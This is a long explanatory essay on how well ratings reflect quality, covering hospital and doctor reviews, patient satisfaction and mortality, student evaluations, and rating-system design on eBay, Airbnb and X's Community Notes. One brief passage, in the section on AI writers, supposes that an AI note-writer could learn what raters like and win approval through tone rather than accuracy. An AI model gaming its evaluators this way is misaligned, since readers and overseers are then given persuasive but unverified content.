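Hospitals' Google ratings have no statistically significant relationship with safety or readmissions. Patients know whether they waited for hours, but few can tell whether a hospital has more surgical complications than others.

Google ratings agree most strongly with Medicare's patient experience scores, which is the least surprising result because Medicare gets those scores by surveying patients. The agreement shows that people who post on Google broadly agree with a wider sample of patients, but it doesn't check the ratings against clinical quality. Ramasubramanian cites earlier research that found similar agreement between Yelp ratings and the patient survey.

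HealthLeaders reports on a comparison of nearly 3,000 hospitals. Of those that ranked best on consumer review sites, 50% to 60% also ranked best in Medicare's overall rating, but 20% ranked worst. Only about 30% ranked best on clinical quality and patient safety.

Other results fit this pattern less well. A 2014 review, *Social Media and Rating Sites as Tools to Understanding Quality of Care*, describes English research by Greaves and co-authors, who found that patients' online ratings of hospitals were related to mortality, readmission and infection rates. Patients can't observe these rates directly, but they may notice dirty wards or overworked staff. In America, *A cross-sectional study assessing the association between online ratings and clinical quality* found that, for only two of nine clinical measures, hospitals with five stars on the review site RateMDs were more likely to perform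 well than hospitals with one star. The gap was small for one of the two, bloodstream infections from catheters: 26% of five-star hospitals beat the national benchmark, compared with 21% of one-star hospitals.

The official ratings are also uncertain. *Hospital Rating Organizations' Quality and Patient Safety Scores* compared Medicare's stars with safety grades from the Leapfrog Group, a nonprofit, and found a correlation of only 0.37. If both were noisy measures of the same thing, with independent errors, removing the noise from Medicare's stars would raise their correlation with Google's ratings from 0.23 to about 0.37, or 62% agreement. But Leapfrog grades only safety, so some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. A Swedish study, *Lack of associations between hospital rating and outcomes*, found no correlation between hospitals' scores on an expert quality index and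 the death rates of their heart patients.

### Individual doctors

*Coverage, Traits, and Geographic Distribution of Online Surgeon Reviews*, published in April 2026, cites surveys in which 86% of people said they read reviews before choosing a physician and 73% preferred one with at least four stars.

In *Online physician ratings fail to predict actual performance on measures of quality* (2017), Daskivich, Houman and colleagues compared the ratings of 78 specialists on five websites with performance scores based on readmissions, length of stay, cost and avoiding unnecessary care, and with reviews by primary care doctors and hospital administrators. They found no significant relationship between the ratings and any of these measures. Depending on the website, between 5% and 32% of the doctors in the bottom quarter for performance were also in the bottom quarter for ratings, compared with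 the 25% expected by chance.

The sample was too small to rule out a modest relationship. With 78 doctors, a true correlation of 0.22, like that for Amazon's stars, would reach statistical significance only about half the time. But the websites did partly agree with one another. In five of ten comparisons, a doctor's rating on one significantly predicted the rating on another. Daskivich and colleagues infer that the sites measure some shared quality unrelated to clinical performance. It could be a doctor's manner or how well the office runs.

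*The Validity of Online Patient Ratings of Physicians* (McGrath, Priestley and colleagues, 2018) made a much larger comparison, covering 41,104 doctors in ten American cities, including 1,142 whom other doctors had chosen for the "America's Top Doctors" list. Overall, patients rated the listed doctors no higher than the rest. The two groups' ratings did differ in family medicine, internal medicine, paediatrics and allergy treatment, where patients and doctors mostly meet face to face in an office. That fits the idea that patients judge best what they can observe, since surgery patients are often unconscious during the operation. However, a doctor with a good manner may also impress colleagues.

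*Do Popular Physician-Rating Websites Provide Consistent Reviews*, a July 2026 study of cancer and blood specialists, describes the existing evidence on how ratings relate to quality as "mixed or weak". Its data cover the number of reviews these doctors have and the spread of their scores, so they can't show whether the reviews are accurate. According to the paper, a patient's prognosis or a dispute with an insurer may lower an oncologist's rating.

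### Satisfied patients and higher mortality

A doctor who wants satisfied patients may be tempted to order a scan they ask for but don't need. In *The Cost of Satisfaction*, Fenton, Jerant and colleagues (2012) used a national survey of 51,946 American adults to examine whether more satisfied patients had worse results. Respondents reported how well their doctors listened, explained things, showed respect and gave them enough time, and rated their care from 0 to 10.

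The researchers compared the most satisfied quarter of patients with the least satisfied quarter, adjusting for age, income, insurance, illness, earlier spending and other factors. In the following year, the most satisfied patients had 12% higher odds of a hospital admission, spent 8.8% more on health care and had 8% lower odds of an emergency visit. The researchers could trace survival for 36,428 people, for nearly four years on average. Among them, the most satisfied had a 26% higher risk of dying (plausible range 5% to 53%).

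One explanation is that satisfied patients got more treatment than they needed, and some of it harmed them. Another is that seriously ill people see their doctors more often and appreciate the attention. Friedberg, Safran and Schneider argued in a letter, *Satisfied to Death* (2012), that the result might be spurious for several methodological reasons. Fenton and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. Satisfied patients reported better health than dissatisfied ones, and when the researchers excluded people who had several chronic diseases and rated their health as poor, the extra risk rose to 44%.

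Comparing patients with the same self-reported health can mislead, because optimists may overrate both their health and their doctor. Suppose two patients each rate their health 7 out of 10, but one is an optimist whose true health is 6. The optimist also gives the doctor a higher score. Among patients with the same reported health, a researcher will then find that the satisfied ones die sooner, even if every doctor gives identical care.

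A larger follow-up by the same group fits this explanation. *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (2019) covered 92,952 people. It found no link between satisfaction and death when it adjusted only for social and demographic differences. When it also adjusted for health status, the most satisfied quarter had a 57% higher risk of death. This link appeared only in women, and neither optimism nor overtreatment obviously explains why.

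Xu, Buta and colleagues re-examined the original survey in *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient‐Reported Care Experiences and Mortality*. They separated deaths that good medical care can prevent from those it can't. Satisfaction predicted only the deaths that care can't prevent, which suggests that satisfied patients were sicker to begin with. Of the five survey questions, only the one about time with the doctor was significantly linked to mortality, and doctors presumably spend more time with very ill patients. Still, dividing the deaths leaves fewer in each group, and deaths from unnecessary operations might not be counted as preventable. More than half of respondents also moved to a different quarter of the satisfaction scale within a year, so one year's answer is a poor guide to a patient's long-run satisfaction.

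Sanghavi, McWilliams and colleagues (2021) tested the overtreatment explanation most directly, in *Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings*. They measured how often the patients of 100,743 primary care professionals received any of eight services with little or no benefit, such as spinal injections for ordinary back pain. They took satisfaction scores from an almost entirely different sample of the same professionals' patients, so an individual's illness or optimism could no longer affect both measures.

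Professionals whose patients received more wasteful care did not get meaningfully better scores. Across ten groups, from least to most wasteful, average scores on nearly every question differed by less than 0.06 points out of 10. The exception was waiting time, where the most wasteful group scored 0.45 points worse than the least wasteful. Some doctors may still order needless tests to please patients, but this evidence suggests that doing so doesn't raise their scores. The data cover only Medicare patients, so younger patients might respond differently.

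The results of comparisons between hospitals are often the opposite of Fenton's. Center for Health Journalism's *Despite benefits, can patient satisfaction scores lead us astray?* describes research in which hospitals with better patient survey scores tended to have lower mortality and fewer readmissions. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* cites a finding by Tsai and co-authors that Medicare paid $2,698 less per major surgery at hospitals with high satisfaction, mainly because patients needed less care afterwards. Averaging over many patients removes most of the effect of individual temperament, but the hospitals themselves still differ. For example, a well-funded hospital may have both friendlier staff and better surgeons.

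### Students' ratings and what they learn

Students attend every class, so they can judge whether a teacher is clear, punctual and fair, but it is harder for them to judge how much they have learned. To test whether student evaluations reflect teaching quality, researchers usually study large courses in which different teachers cover the same material in separate sections and all students take the same exam. If they do, sections with better-rated teachers should get higher marks.

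In 1981, Peter Cohen combined studies of this kind and found a correlation of 0.43 between evaluations and learning, or 64% pairwise agreement. Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of Faculty's Teaching Effectiveness*, reanalysed the evidence and found that the high figure came from small studies. A course with only five sections can easily produce a large correlation by chance, and the correlation must be about 0.88 to be statistically significant. If journals prefer significant results, the small studies they publish will exaggerate the relationship. Large studies showed little or no correlation, and the new meta-analysis found no significant relationship.

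A shared exam also measures only what students know at the end of that course. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, followed more than 10,000 students at the US Air Force Academy, which assigns students to professors at random and requires them to take follow-up courses. Students of better-rated professors tended to do better in the current course but worse in later, related ones. One explanation is that some professors taught closely to the exam and were rated highly for it, while others demanded a deeper understanding that helped students later. Random assignment makes this strong evidence about the academy, but the result may not apply elsewhere, because a military college with standardised courses is unusual.

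Students can misjudge how much they have learned. In an experiment for *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (2019), Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues assigned introductory physics students at Harvard to either a polished lecture or an active class, where students tried problems in small groups before the instructor explained the solution. Both classes used the same material, and the groups swapped methods for a second topic. Students in the active classes scored nearly half a standard deviation higher on a test but felt they had learned less.

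The researchers attribute this partly to effort. Struggling with a problem makes students aware of what they don't understand, while a fluent lecture makes the subject seem easy. The test came straight after each class, so it doesn't show how much students remembered months later. But a university that ranked these classes by how much students felt they had learned would have ranked the less effective method higher.

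### Hidden quality or too few ratings

The hospital results are the best evidence that agreement falls as quality becomes harder to perceive, because the same raters judge the same hospitals and only the kind of quality changes. Still, Google stars had some relationship with mortality, and the English ratings were associated with infections. Patients may notice signs of good management that go along with quality they can't see.

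Comparing drivers with doctors is less informative because doctors have far fewer ratings, averaging between five and six each in McGrath and colleagues' data. If differences between doctors explain as little of the variation in ratings as differences between Uber drivers do, the mean of five ratings would have a reliability of only 0.19. A true correlation of 0.5 with clinical quality would then appear as 0.22, before allowing for errors in the clinical measures. Some of the apparent failure of doctors' ratings may therefore be due to too few ratings rather than patients' inability to judge.

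A shortage of ratings can't explain the Air Force Academy and Harvard results in the same way, because random error doesn't systematically make students prefer the teaching that helps them less.

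## Ways to make marketplace ratings more informative

A better rating system can make more use of what people notice, but it cannot show whether a hospital prevents infections if patients have no way of noticing. Some designs change how a site calculates scores from existing ratings, and others change what it asks raters or when it publishes their answers.

### Counting the sales that nobody rated

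Buyers on eBay can rate a sale positive, neutral or negative. The site displays the percentage of a seller's ratings that are positive, leaving out neutral ones. Filippas and colleagues cite research by Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis, who found that the median seller scored 100% and that even a seller at the tenth percentile scored 98.21%. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (Garg and Johari, 2018) cites the same research, which also found that more eBay sales end in a dispute than in a negative rating, so many unhappy buyers evidently leave no rating.

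In *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (2015), Nosko and Tadelis proposed dividing the positives by all of a seller's sales, so that silence counts against the seller. For example:

| | Seller A | Seller B |
|---|---|---|
| Positive ratings | 99 | 99 |
| Negative ratings | 1 | 1 |
| Sales | 120 | 150 |
| Positives as a share of ratings | 99% | 99% |
| Positives as a share of sales | 82.5% | 66% |

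A field experiment on eBay tested the number of positive ratings per sale as a measure of seller quality. For a randomly chosen group of shoppers, the search ranking favoured sellers who scored higher on this measure. These shoppers were more likely to buy on eBay again than those who saw the ordinary ranking. Repeat buying is a good outcome to measure because shoppers don't return to a site to do a seller a favour. However, shoppers didn't see the new score, so the experiment shows only that it works for ranking. If eBay displayed it, sellers would have a reason to pester every customer for a rating, and whether a customer left one might then depend more on the pestering than on the service.

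A missing rating is evidence of a bad experience only if unhappy buyers are more likely than happy ones to stay silent. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023) estimated the difference in *Learning from Online Ratings* by fitting a model to eBay data on sellers who first listed an item in March 2011. In the model, once a seller's reputation is settled, about 74% of buyers who have a good experience leave a rating, compared with 7% of those who have a bad one. They also surveyed 1,000 American online shoppers, who thought on average that a high-quality eBay seller gives 88% of buyers a good experience and a "not-so-good" seller 49%.

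Based on these numbers, about 99% of the better seller's ratings would be positive, compared with 91% of the worse seller's. As a share of all sales, positive ratings would be 65% for the better seller and 36% for the worse one. Including unrated sales therefore widens the gap from 8 percentage points to 29.

But buyers also leave no rating for other reasons. Hui and colleagues found that buyers rated a new seller's later sales slightly less often than the first ones, by about half a percentage point for every ten sales. They also studied sellers who had received a negative rating by mistake. While that rating was visible, before the buyer withdrew it, other buyers became about four percentage points more likely to leave a rating, usually a positive one. A mistaken negative rating could therefore raise a seller's positives per sale. These effects are small compared with a gap of 29 points,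 but rating habits may differ more between product categories, and a site would need to allow for that before comparing a bookseller with someone who sells circuit breakers.

### Scores based on very few ratings

A seller with five positive ratings out of five has a score of 100%, and one with 95 out of 100 has 95%, although most shoppers would be safer with the second. One remedy is to rank sellers by a cautious estimate of their true score. The usual choice is the Wilson lower bound, which comes from a formula that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927:

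lower bound = [p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)]/(1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of positive ratings, n is the number of ratings, and z is 1.96 for a 95% range. With five positives out of five, p is 1 and the formula simplifies to n/(n + z²), or 5/8.84, which is 0.57. With 95 positives out of 100, the result is 0.89, so the seller with 100 ratings ranks first.

We can use the same formula to check whether chance could explain the difference between the two eBay sellers. If we treat each sale as a trial that either produces a positive rating or doesn't, the 95% ranges are 75% to 88% for seller A and 58% to 73% for seller B. The ranges don't overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

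The bound ignores how good sellers usually are. A seller with 70 positives out of 100 gets 0.60 and so ranks above the newcomer with five out of five. If sellers on the site satisfy 90% of their customers on average, this order is almost certainly wrong. The site can instead pull each score towards its average, as in the earlier examples with Amazon stars. If it adds 20 imaginary ratings, 18 of them positive, to every seller's record, the newcomer scores 92% and the other seller 73%.

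Ranking by the lower bound also puts sellers with no ratings at the bottom, where they will struggle to get any. It corrects only for random error, so if the newcomer buys ten positive reviews, the bound rises from 0.57 to 0.80.

### Publishing both sides' reviews at once

Guests and hosts on Airbnb review each other. Before 2014, the site published each review as soon as it arrived, so a guest who criticised a host risked criticism in return. According to Boston University's *How harnessing curiosity can improve online reviews*, Airbnb then tested a system that hid both reviews until guest and host had each submitted theirs, or until two weeks after checkout.

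*Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021) reports a randomized experiment from May and June 2014. Among guests who left a review, the share giving five stars fell from 74% to 73%. The share of reviews with negative text, as classified by a computer model, rose from 13% to 14%. The sample was large enough that these changes are unlikely to be due to chance, but a shopper would hardly notice them.

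The new system had a clearer effect on how quickly people responded. Hosts became 74% more likely to write a review within a day of the guest's review, and guests became 39% more likely to do so after the host's. Fradkin and colleagues think people reviewed more because they were curious about what the other person had written and wanted the reviews to become visible. They also found less retaliation, but no sign that the change helped guests avoid poor listings.

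Retaliation therefore seems to explain only a small part of why ratings are so high. Scores also rose in all five marketplaces that Filippas and colleagues examined, even though these already prevented retaliation.

Airbnb also tried paying for missing reviews. *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2022) describes an experiment in which the company offered guests a coupon for reviewing listings that had no reviews yet. The extra reviews were more negative on average, but the number of nights sold didn't change, and the quality of guests' stays at these listings didn't improve. In a Platform Papers piece with the same title, Fradkin attributes this to the paid-for reviews being less closely related to quality than the voluntary ones. A lower average rating doesn't necessarily mean that ratings are more accurate, so any new design needs to be checked against something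 other than the ratings themselves.

### Words in place of numbers

Garg and Johari tested new rating scales on the freelance marketplace whose rating inflation Filippas and colleagues had studied. For 90 days in the summer of 2018, the site added an optional, private question to the form that employers fill in after a job. It randomly assigned each employer to one version of the question or to a control group with no extra question, and 66,755 employers submitted feedback.

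In one version of the rating question, employers scored the freelancer from 0 to 5. In another, they answered the same question by choosing from "Terrible", "Mediocre", "Good", "Great", "Phenomenal" and "Best possible freelancer!" In others, they compared the freelancer with their expectations or with people they had hired before. Each worded scale had several positive answers, so employers could be kind without choosing the top one. Garg and Johari reasoned that people don't feel very dishonest giving five stars for mediocre work, because five stars has come to mean "fine", but would feel more dishonest calling that work the best they had ever paid for.

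On the numeric scale, 80.6% of ratings were fives, while at most 35.8% were in the top category on the worded scales. Promising employers that their answer wouldn't affect the freelancer's score made almost no difference, although the question was already private. Shuffling the answers had a somewhat larger effect, because employers tended to pick whichever came first.

To check whether the wider spread of ratings was informative, the researchers looked at which freelancers the same employer rehired during the test. Freelancers who got a five on the numeric scale were rehired at 1.18 times the average rate, while those whom employers called the best they had hired were rehired at 1.56 times the average rate. Part of this difference is automatic, because employers put about a third of freelancers or fewer in the "best" category but gave four-fifths a five. That selectivity is still useful,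 because a site can't use the numeric scale to find the best people among all those with a five. Employers almost never rehired anyone they had given less than five, so the numeric scale worked mainly as a warning about bad work.

Garg and Johari also estimated how quickly each scale would put freelancers in the right order. If a freelancer has k ratings, the share of pairs in the wrong order eventually shrinks roughly in proportion to

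e^(−rk)

where r depends on how differently employers rate freelancers of neighbouring quality. A scale with twice the r needs about half as many ratings. The numeric scale had the lowest r of all, and choosing better words helped more than changing how many points each answer was worth. These estimates judged a freelancer's quality from about three ratings by employers who saw other versions of the question, so they are noisy and not independent of opinion. In a separate test on Mechanical Turk, where the researchers did have expert ratings of the items, scales that looked much alike performed very differently. A site would therefore have to test its wording before relying on it.

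The worded ratings showed no visible inflation over the 90 days, whereas the average on a new numeric scale on the same site had risen from about 3.8 to 4.1 in its first three months in 2007. But scores from employers who gave many ratings rose gradually, perhaps by a point after 100 ratings. A larger uncertainty is whether worded ratings would inflate if they became public. Private scores on this site had started rising as soon as they counted towards a freelancer's reputation, and "Best Freelancer I've Hired" could become the polite answer, just as five stars did. Worded scales also need careful translation, and they don't stop sellers from buying fake praise.

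### Adjusting for who gave the rating

A plain average of star ratings doesn't adjust for how strict each reviewer is. In *Aggregation of Consumer Ratings* (2018), Weijia Dai, Ginger Jin, Jungmin Lee and Michael Luca developed an alternative for Yelp restaurant ratings that accounts for differences in reviewers' strictness and accuracy, the influence of earlier reviews, and changes in a restaurant's quality over time.

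People who review many restaurants reveal how strict they are. If one reviewer typically gives 0.6 stars less than others do for the same restaurants, the method adds 0.6 to that person's ratings, and it subtracts 0.6 from those of someone equally lenient. Three stars from the strict reviewer then count as 3.6, and four from the lenient one as 3.4. To combine the corrected ratings, a simplified version of the method gives each one the weight

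1/(σ² + vt)

where σ is the typical size of the reviewer's random errors, t is the rating's age in years, and v measures how fast restaurants change. For new ratings, a reviewer whose errors are half as large counts four times as much. Old ratings gradually lose weight, which matters more for a restaurant with a new chef than for a novel.

In the Uber data, differences between riders explained 30% of the variation in ratings. If Uber knew exactly how strict each rider was, it could correct for this, removing nearly a third of the noise and reaching the same reliability with about a third fewer ratings.

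Dai and colleagues found that even a simple version of their adjustment was considerably more informative than the plain average. But they calculated this gain within their own model and didn't compare the results with an independent judgement of the food. The method also has to infer a reviewer's accuracy from how well their ratings fit everyone else's. A vegetarian in a town of steakhouses could therefore look inaccurate and lose influence, even though other vegetarians would find those ratings the most useful. And if all reviewers become more lenient at the same rate, comparing them with one another won't reveal it.

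### Whether 25 sales are enough

Hui and colleagues are far more optimistic about ordinary ratings than most research on inflation and selection bias. In their simulations of eBay, a buyer can judge whether a seller is of high or low quality with 95% accuracy after 25 sales, when the seller has about 17 ratings. Assuming that every new seller is good would be right 69% of the time, because that is the share of new sellers the survey respondents believed to be good.

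The simulated buyers do this by correcting for bias that real shoppers may overlook. They know how reluctant people are to leave a bad rating, and they see each seller's full history, including every unrated sale. According to Nosko and Tadelis, eBay doesn't show shoppers the unrated sales. We estimate from the model's figures that a buyer who saw 17 ratings but no unrated sales would be right only about 85% of the time. Even reaching that accuracy would require treating a seller with two negative ratings out of 17 as a poor one.

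The model also assumes only two kinds of seller, who never change, and the gap between them in the survey was wide: 88% of experiences with the better sellers were good, compared with 49% for the worse ones. If the worse sellers satisfied 75% of their buyers, they would still have twice as many unhappy customers as the better ones, but reaching the same accuracy would take roughly eight times as many sales, or about 200.

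Even 25 sales is a lot for most newcomers. The new sellers in the data averaged 24 sales in their first year, but the busiest 5% averaged 324, so the other 95% averaged only about eight. In a further simulation, learning was faster when unhappy buyers left ratings as readily as happy ones, but the results of Airbnb's coupons suggest that extra reviews may be less informative than voluntary ones.

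In this model, a seller's "quality" is how likely they are to give buyers a good experience. Buying a shoddy item counts as a good experience if the seller described it honestly, priced it fairly and sent it quickly. Buyers can judge most of that when they open the parcel, so eBay ratings could quickly identify reliable sellers even if Amazon's stars remain a poor guide to which smoke alarms will detect a fire.

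## Voting systems designed to find accurate answers

Correcting for strict reviewers or unrated sales measures customers' satisfaction better, but satisfied customers can still be wrong about a fact. Two other voting systems try to find the accurate answer even when it isn't the most popular one. Community Notes, on the social network X, publishes corrections that people who usually disagree with each other find helpful. "Surprisingly popular" voting picks the answer that gets more votes than the voters expected.

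### How Community Notes counts votes

X, then called Twitter, launched Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. At first, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful", a rule that an organised group could exploit. In March 2022, the site replaced simple vote counting with bridging, which favours notes approved by people who usually disagree, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026).

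Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the model they built for this at Twitter. It predicts each rating, counting "helpful" as 1 and "not helpful" as 0:

rating = general level + rater's leniency + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The program uses only the record of who gave which rating, and it doesn't check any facts. It searches for the values on the right-hand side that reproduce the known ratings with the smallest squared errors. Raters who often approve the same notes end up with similar viewpoints, and raters who often contradict each other end up with viewpoints of opposite sign. "Quality" means the approval that leniency and viewpoint can't explain.

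Suppose that left-wing raters have a viewpoint of +1 and right-wing raters −1, that all raters are equally lenient, and that the general level is 0.2. Left-wing raters strongly like note A and supply most of its ratings. Both sides mildly like note B.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings from the left | 80 | 50 |
| Ratings from the right | 20 | 50 |
| Approval on the left | 95% | 70% |
| Approval on the right | 10% | 70% |
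| Approval among all ratings | 78% | 70% |
| Average of the two sides | 52.5% | 70% |
| Quality term | 0.27 | 0.43 |

Note A wins a simple vote, but the site publishes only note B because the 2022 rules require a quality term of at least 0.40. Averaging the two sides and subtracting the general level would give quality terms of 0.325 for note A and 0.50 for note B, but the program also penalises large values, which shrinks both terms.

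The penalty is five times heavier on quality than on viewpoint, which matters most when only one side votes. If 95% of left-wing raters approved note A and nobody else rated it, the ratings alone couldn't show whether the note was good or merely left-wing. The program would attribute most of the approval to viewpoint, because that carries the smaller penalty, and the quality term would be only 0.12.

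The 2022 rules also required at least five ratings for each note and ten from each rater. After a first run, the program dropped raters whose early ratings matched its provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time, as well as people who had written unpopular notes, and then ran again. These filters removed about half of the raters. They keep out careless raters, but they could also remove people who are right when most others are wrong.

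X has continued to adjust the system. By March 2026 a separate filter was blocking notes whose early ratings were sharply polarised, even if most were positive, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*. X publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can check how it reaches its decisions.

### How accurate the published notes are

The best-known test of accuracy concerns COVID-19 vaccines. UC San Diego's *Study Finds X's (Formerly Twitter's) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers* describes a 2024 paper in the medical journal JAMA by John Ayers, Mathew Allen and others. Of 45,783 notes from the programme's first year on the main site, 657 dealt with COVID-19 vaccination. A team that included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist judged a random sample of 205 of these, and rated 97.5% entirely accurate, 2% partly accurate and 0.5% inaccurate.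 CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say* reports that the judges agreed on accuracy 96% of the time before they discussed their differences.

With a sample of only 205 notes, the true accuracy rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 94% to 99%, which is still high. But one of the researchers said the notes typically addressed obvious misinformation, so the result may not carry over to disputed economic statistics or breaking news. We would also need to know how accurate the rejected notes were before crediting bridging with this result, since volunteers may write mostly accurate vaccine notes anyway.

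Wojcik and colleagues compared the old and new rules directly, but they measured persuasion rather than accuracy. In a survey of Twitter users, people who saw notes chosen by bridging were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. Notes chosen by the 84% rule reduced agreement by 22%. Republicans found the bridging notes about 10 percentage points more helpful than the alternatives, and Democrats about three points.

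The researchers had used the same survey to choose among several algorithms, so the chosen algorithm's result was probably due partly to luck. In a new survey four months later, the reduction was 26%. That survey also included notes slightly below the standard for publication, which could partly explain why the reduction was smaller.

*Trust the crowd* found that crowdsourced fact-checks reduce confidence in misinformation as much as expert ones. An inaccurate note could therefore mislead many readers, which makes independent checks of notes on subjects other than vaccines more important.

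### Missing and late notes

Most false posts that fact-checkers identify never get a note. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found that 93.1% of the posts it examined spreading false claims about the November 2026 American elections had no note, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). Only 13 posts had one, which implies a sample of about 190.

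Part of the shortage comes from a lack of raters. R Street Institute analysed 423,915 notes written between September 2025 and March 2026. Only 8.9% of the notes written by people were published. Among those that reached a verdict, 68.5% were successful, which implies that only about 13% ever reached one. The median wait for a verdict was about six hours after a note was written, and a popular post can reach much of its audience in that time. According to a public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, criticism of such delays led X to announce a pilot of a new scoring method in November 2025.

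The other cause is the rule itself, which more raters wouldn't fix. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) reached the conclusion in their title, *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, after studying all 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings up to March 2025, together with data on political divisions in 13 countries. If one party's supporters reject every correction of their candidate, accurate corrections stay hidden along with unfair ones. Election falsehoods are therefore a particularly hard test, and coverage may be better for scams or doctored photographs.

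### Manipulation and AI writers

Bridging makes it hard for one group to publish a note but fairly easy to remove one. In the example above, if the right's approval of note B fell from 70% to 60%, the note's quality term would drop from 0.43 to 0.39, and the note would disappear.

Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes an apparent case of organized voting against a note. The note, which corrected a false story about Jacqueline Kennedy, became visible after about three hours. The person who posted the story then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and it lost its status about a day later. Other raters might have turned against it anyway, but the Tow Center found at least twenty similar appeals from that Telegram channel and one other.

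AI programs now write many of the notes, while people still rate them. In R Street Institute's data, 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, or 7.4% of the total. X published 18.0% of these, about twice the rate for human notes. Among the AI notes that received a verdict, 88.8% were published. AI programs could write notes only on posts they considered misleading, whereas people could also add context to accurate posts, so the overall rates aren't quite comparable. But AI notes also had a higher publication rate within each major topic, including politics, where X published 15.8% of AI notes and 5.7% of human notes.

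Raters praised the AI notes for their directness, sources and neutral tone, and most often criticised them as unnecessary. These opinions don't establish that the notes were more accurate. An AI writer that learns what raters like could raise its success rate by improving its tone without improving its facts. Accuracy has become a more pressing question because eight AI bots write half of X's notes, according to a later report linked from Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker*.

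### Meta's version

Meta ended its American fact-checking programme in 2025 and introduced its own Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Under the rules in Meta's *Community Notes*, as updated in September 2026, people who have disagreed about earlier notes must agree that a new one is helpful before it is published. A contributor's ratings count only after the first ten. A published note can disappear if opinion changes during its first two weeks, but after that its status is fixed. A note doesn't limit how widely the post it is attached to can spread.

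Meta says that more than 1.4 million contributors have produced over 50,000 notes, and that more than 200 million Americans saw one in July 2026. *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) points out that this is only 0.036 published notes per contributor. The figures also don't measure whether the notes are accurate.

Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked for notes on posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had debunked since April 2025. He found notes on 3.0% of the Instagram posts and 20.5% of the X posts. Meta replied that its system is newer and labels twice as many posts a day as its American fact-checkers did. Meta's system could miss most of the posts AFP debunked and still label more posts than the fact-checkers did if volunteers correct different things from professionals.

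Mantzarlis later collected 6,519 notes from the month before the November elections. In *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks*, he reports that about a quarter concerned American politics, and that many offered opinions or unnecessary context. Some corrected politicians, whose posts Meta had barred its fact-checkers from flagging. Meta hasn't released the ratings or the rejected notes, so he could collect only published notes, and nobody outside the company can measure how well its version of bridging separates good notes from bad ones.

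In September 2026, Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries. Its Oversight Board warned that notes cannot sufficiently replace professional fact-checking and urged the company to keep both, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

### When agreement between opponents is good evidence

Suppose left-wing raters approve 80% of notes that correct claims popular on the right, whether or not the notes are accurate, while right-wing raters approve 60% of the accurate ones and 20% of the inaccurate ones. Only right-wing approval is then evidence of accuracy, because it is three times as likely when a note is accurate. If a note starts with an even chance of being accurate, one right-wing approval raises that chance to 75%, and a second, independent one raises it to 90%.

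The argument for bridging depends on the two sides having different biases. When they share a mistake, their agreement is much weaker evidence of accuracy. Left-wing and right-wing programmers would presumably both have approved the Stack Overflow code that turned off identity checks, because it ran. Raters may also agree because a note is polite and well written. Bridging can't correct what nobody writes about, a limitation that *Community Notes* (2025) calls bias due to omission.

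A published note therefore deserves some trust, but the absence of one is very weak evidence that a post is true.

### Surprisingly popular answers

Many people wrongly believe that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Bridging would be little help here, because there is no reason to expect Democrats and Republicans to make different mistakes about it. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes an alternative in which each voter gives an answer and predicts how other people will answer. The winner is whichever answer gets more votes than predicted.

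People who think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania expect almost everyone to agree with them. Those who know it is Harrisburg usually also know that the mistake is common, so they expect to be in the minority. The average predicted share of "yes" votes is therefore very high. The actual share is lower, so "no" wins.

Prelec and colleagues use an idealised example to show why weighting votes by confidence isn't enough. They compare two questions: whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, which it isn't, and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. Voters know how people would vote if the answer were yes and if it were no, but they don't know which answer is correct.

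| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" votes if yes were correct | 95% | 67% |
| "Yes" votes if no were correct | 67% | 17% |
| Actual "yes" votes | 67% | 67% |
| Average predicted "yes" votes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

In both cases, "yes" voters are 67% confident and "no" voters 83% confident. The votes and confidence levels are identical but the correct answers are opposite, so no formula that uses only votes and confidence can get both questions right. Voters' predictions of the vote split make it possible to tell the two cases apart. Each voter's prediction lies between the two possible results, because the voter isn't sure which applies. An answer gets more votes if it is true than if it is false, so the correct answer's actual share must exceed the average prediction.

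The researchers tested the method on 490 items. They asked people about state capitals and general knowledge, had dermatologists judge whether skin lesions were malignant, and had art professionals and laypeople estimate the prices of artworks. The method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. Errors fell by 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where people mostly predicted that votes would split fairly evenly, which gave the method less information.

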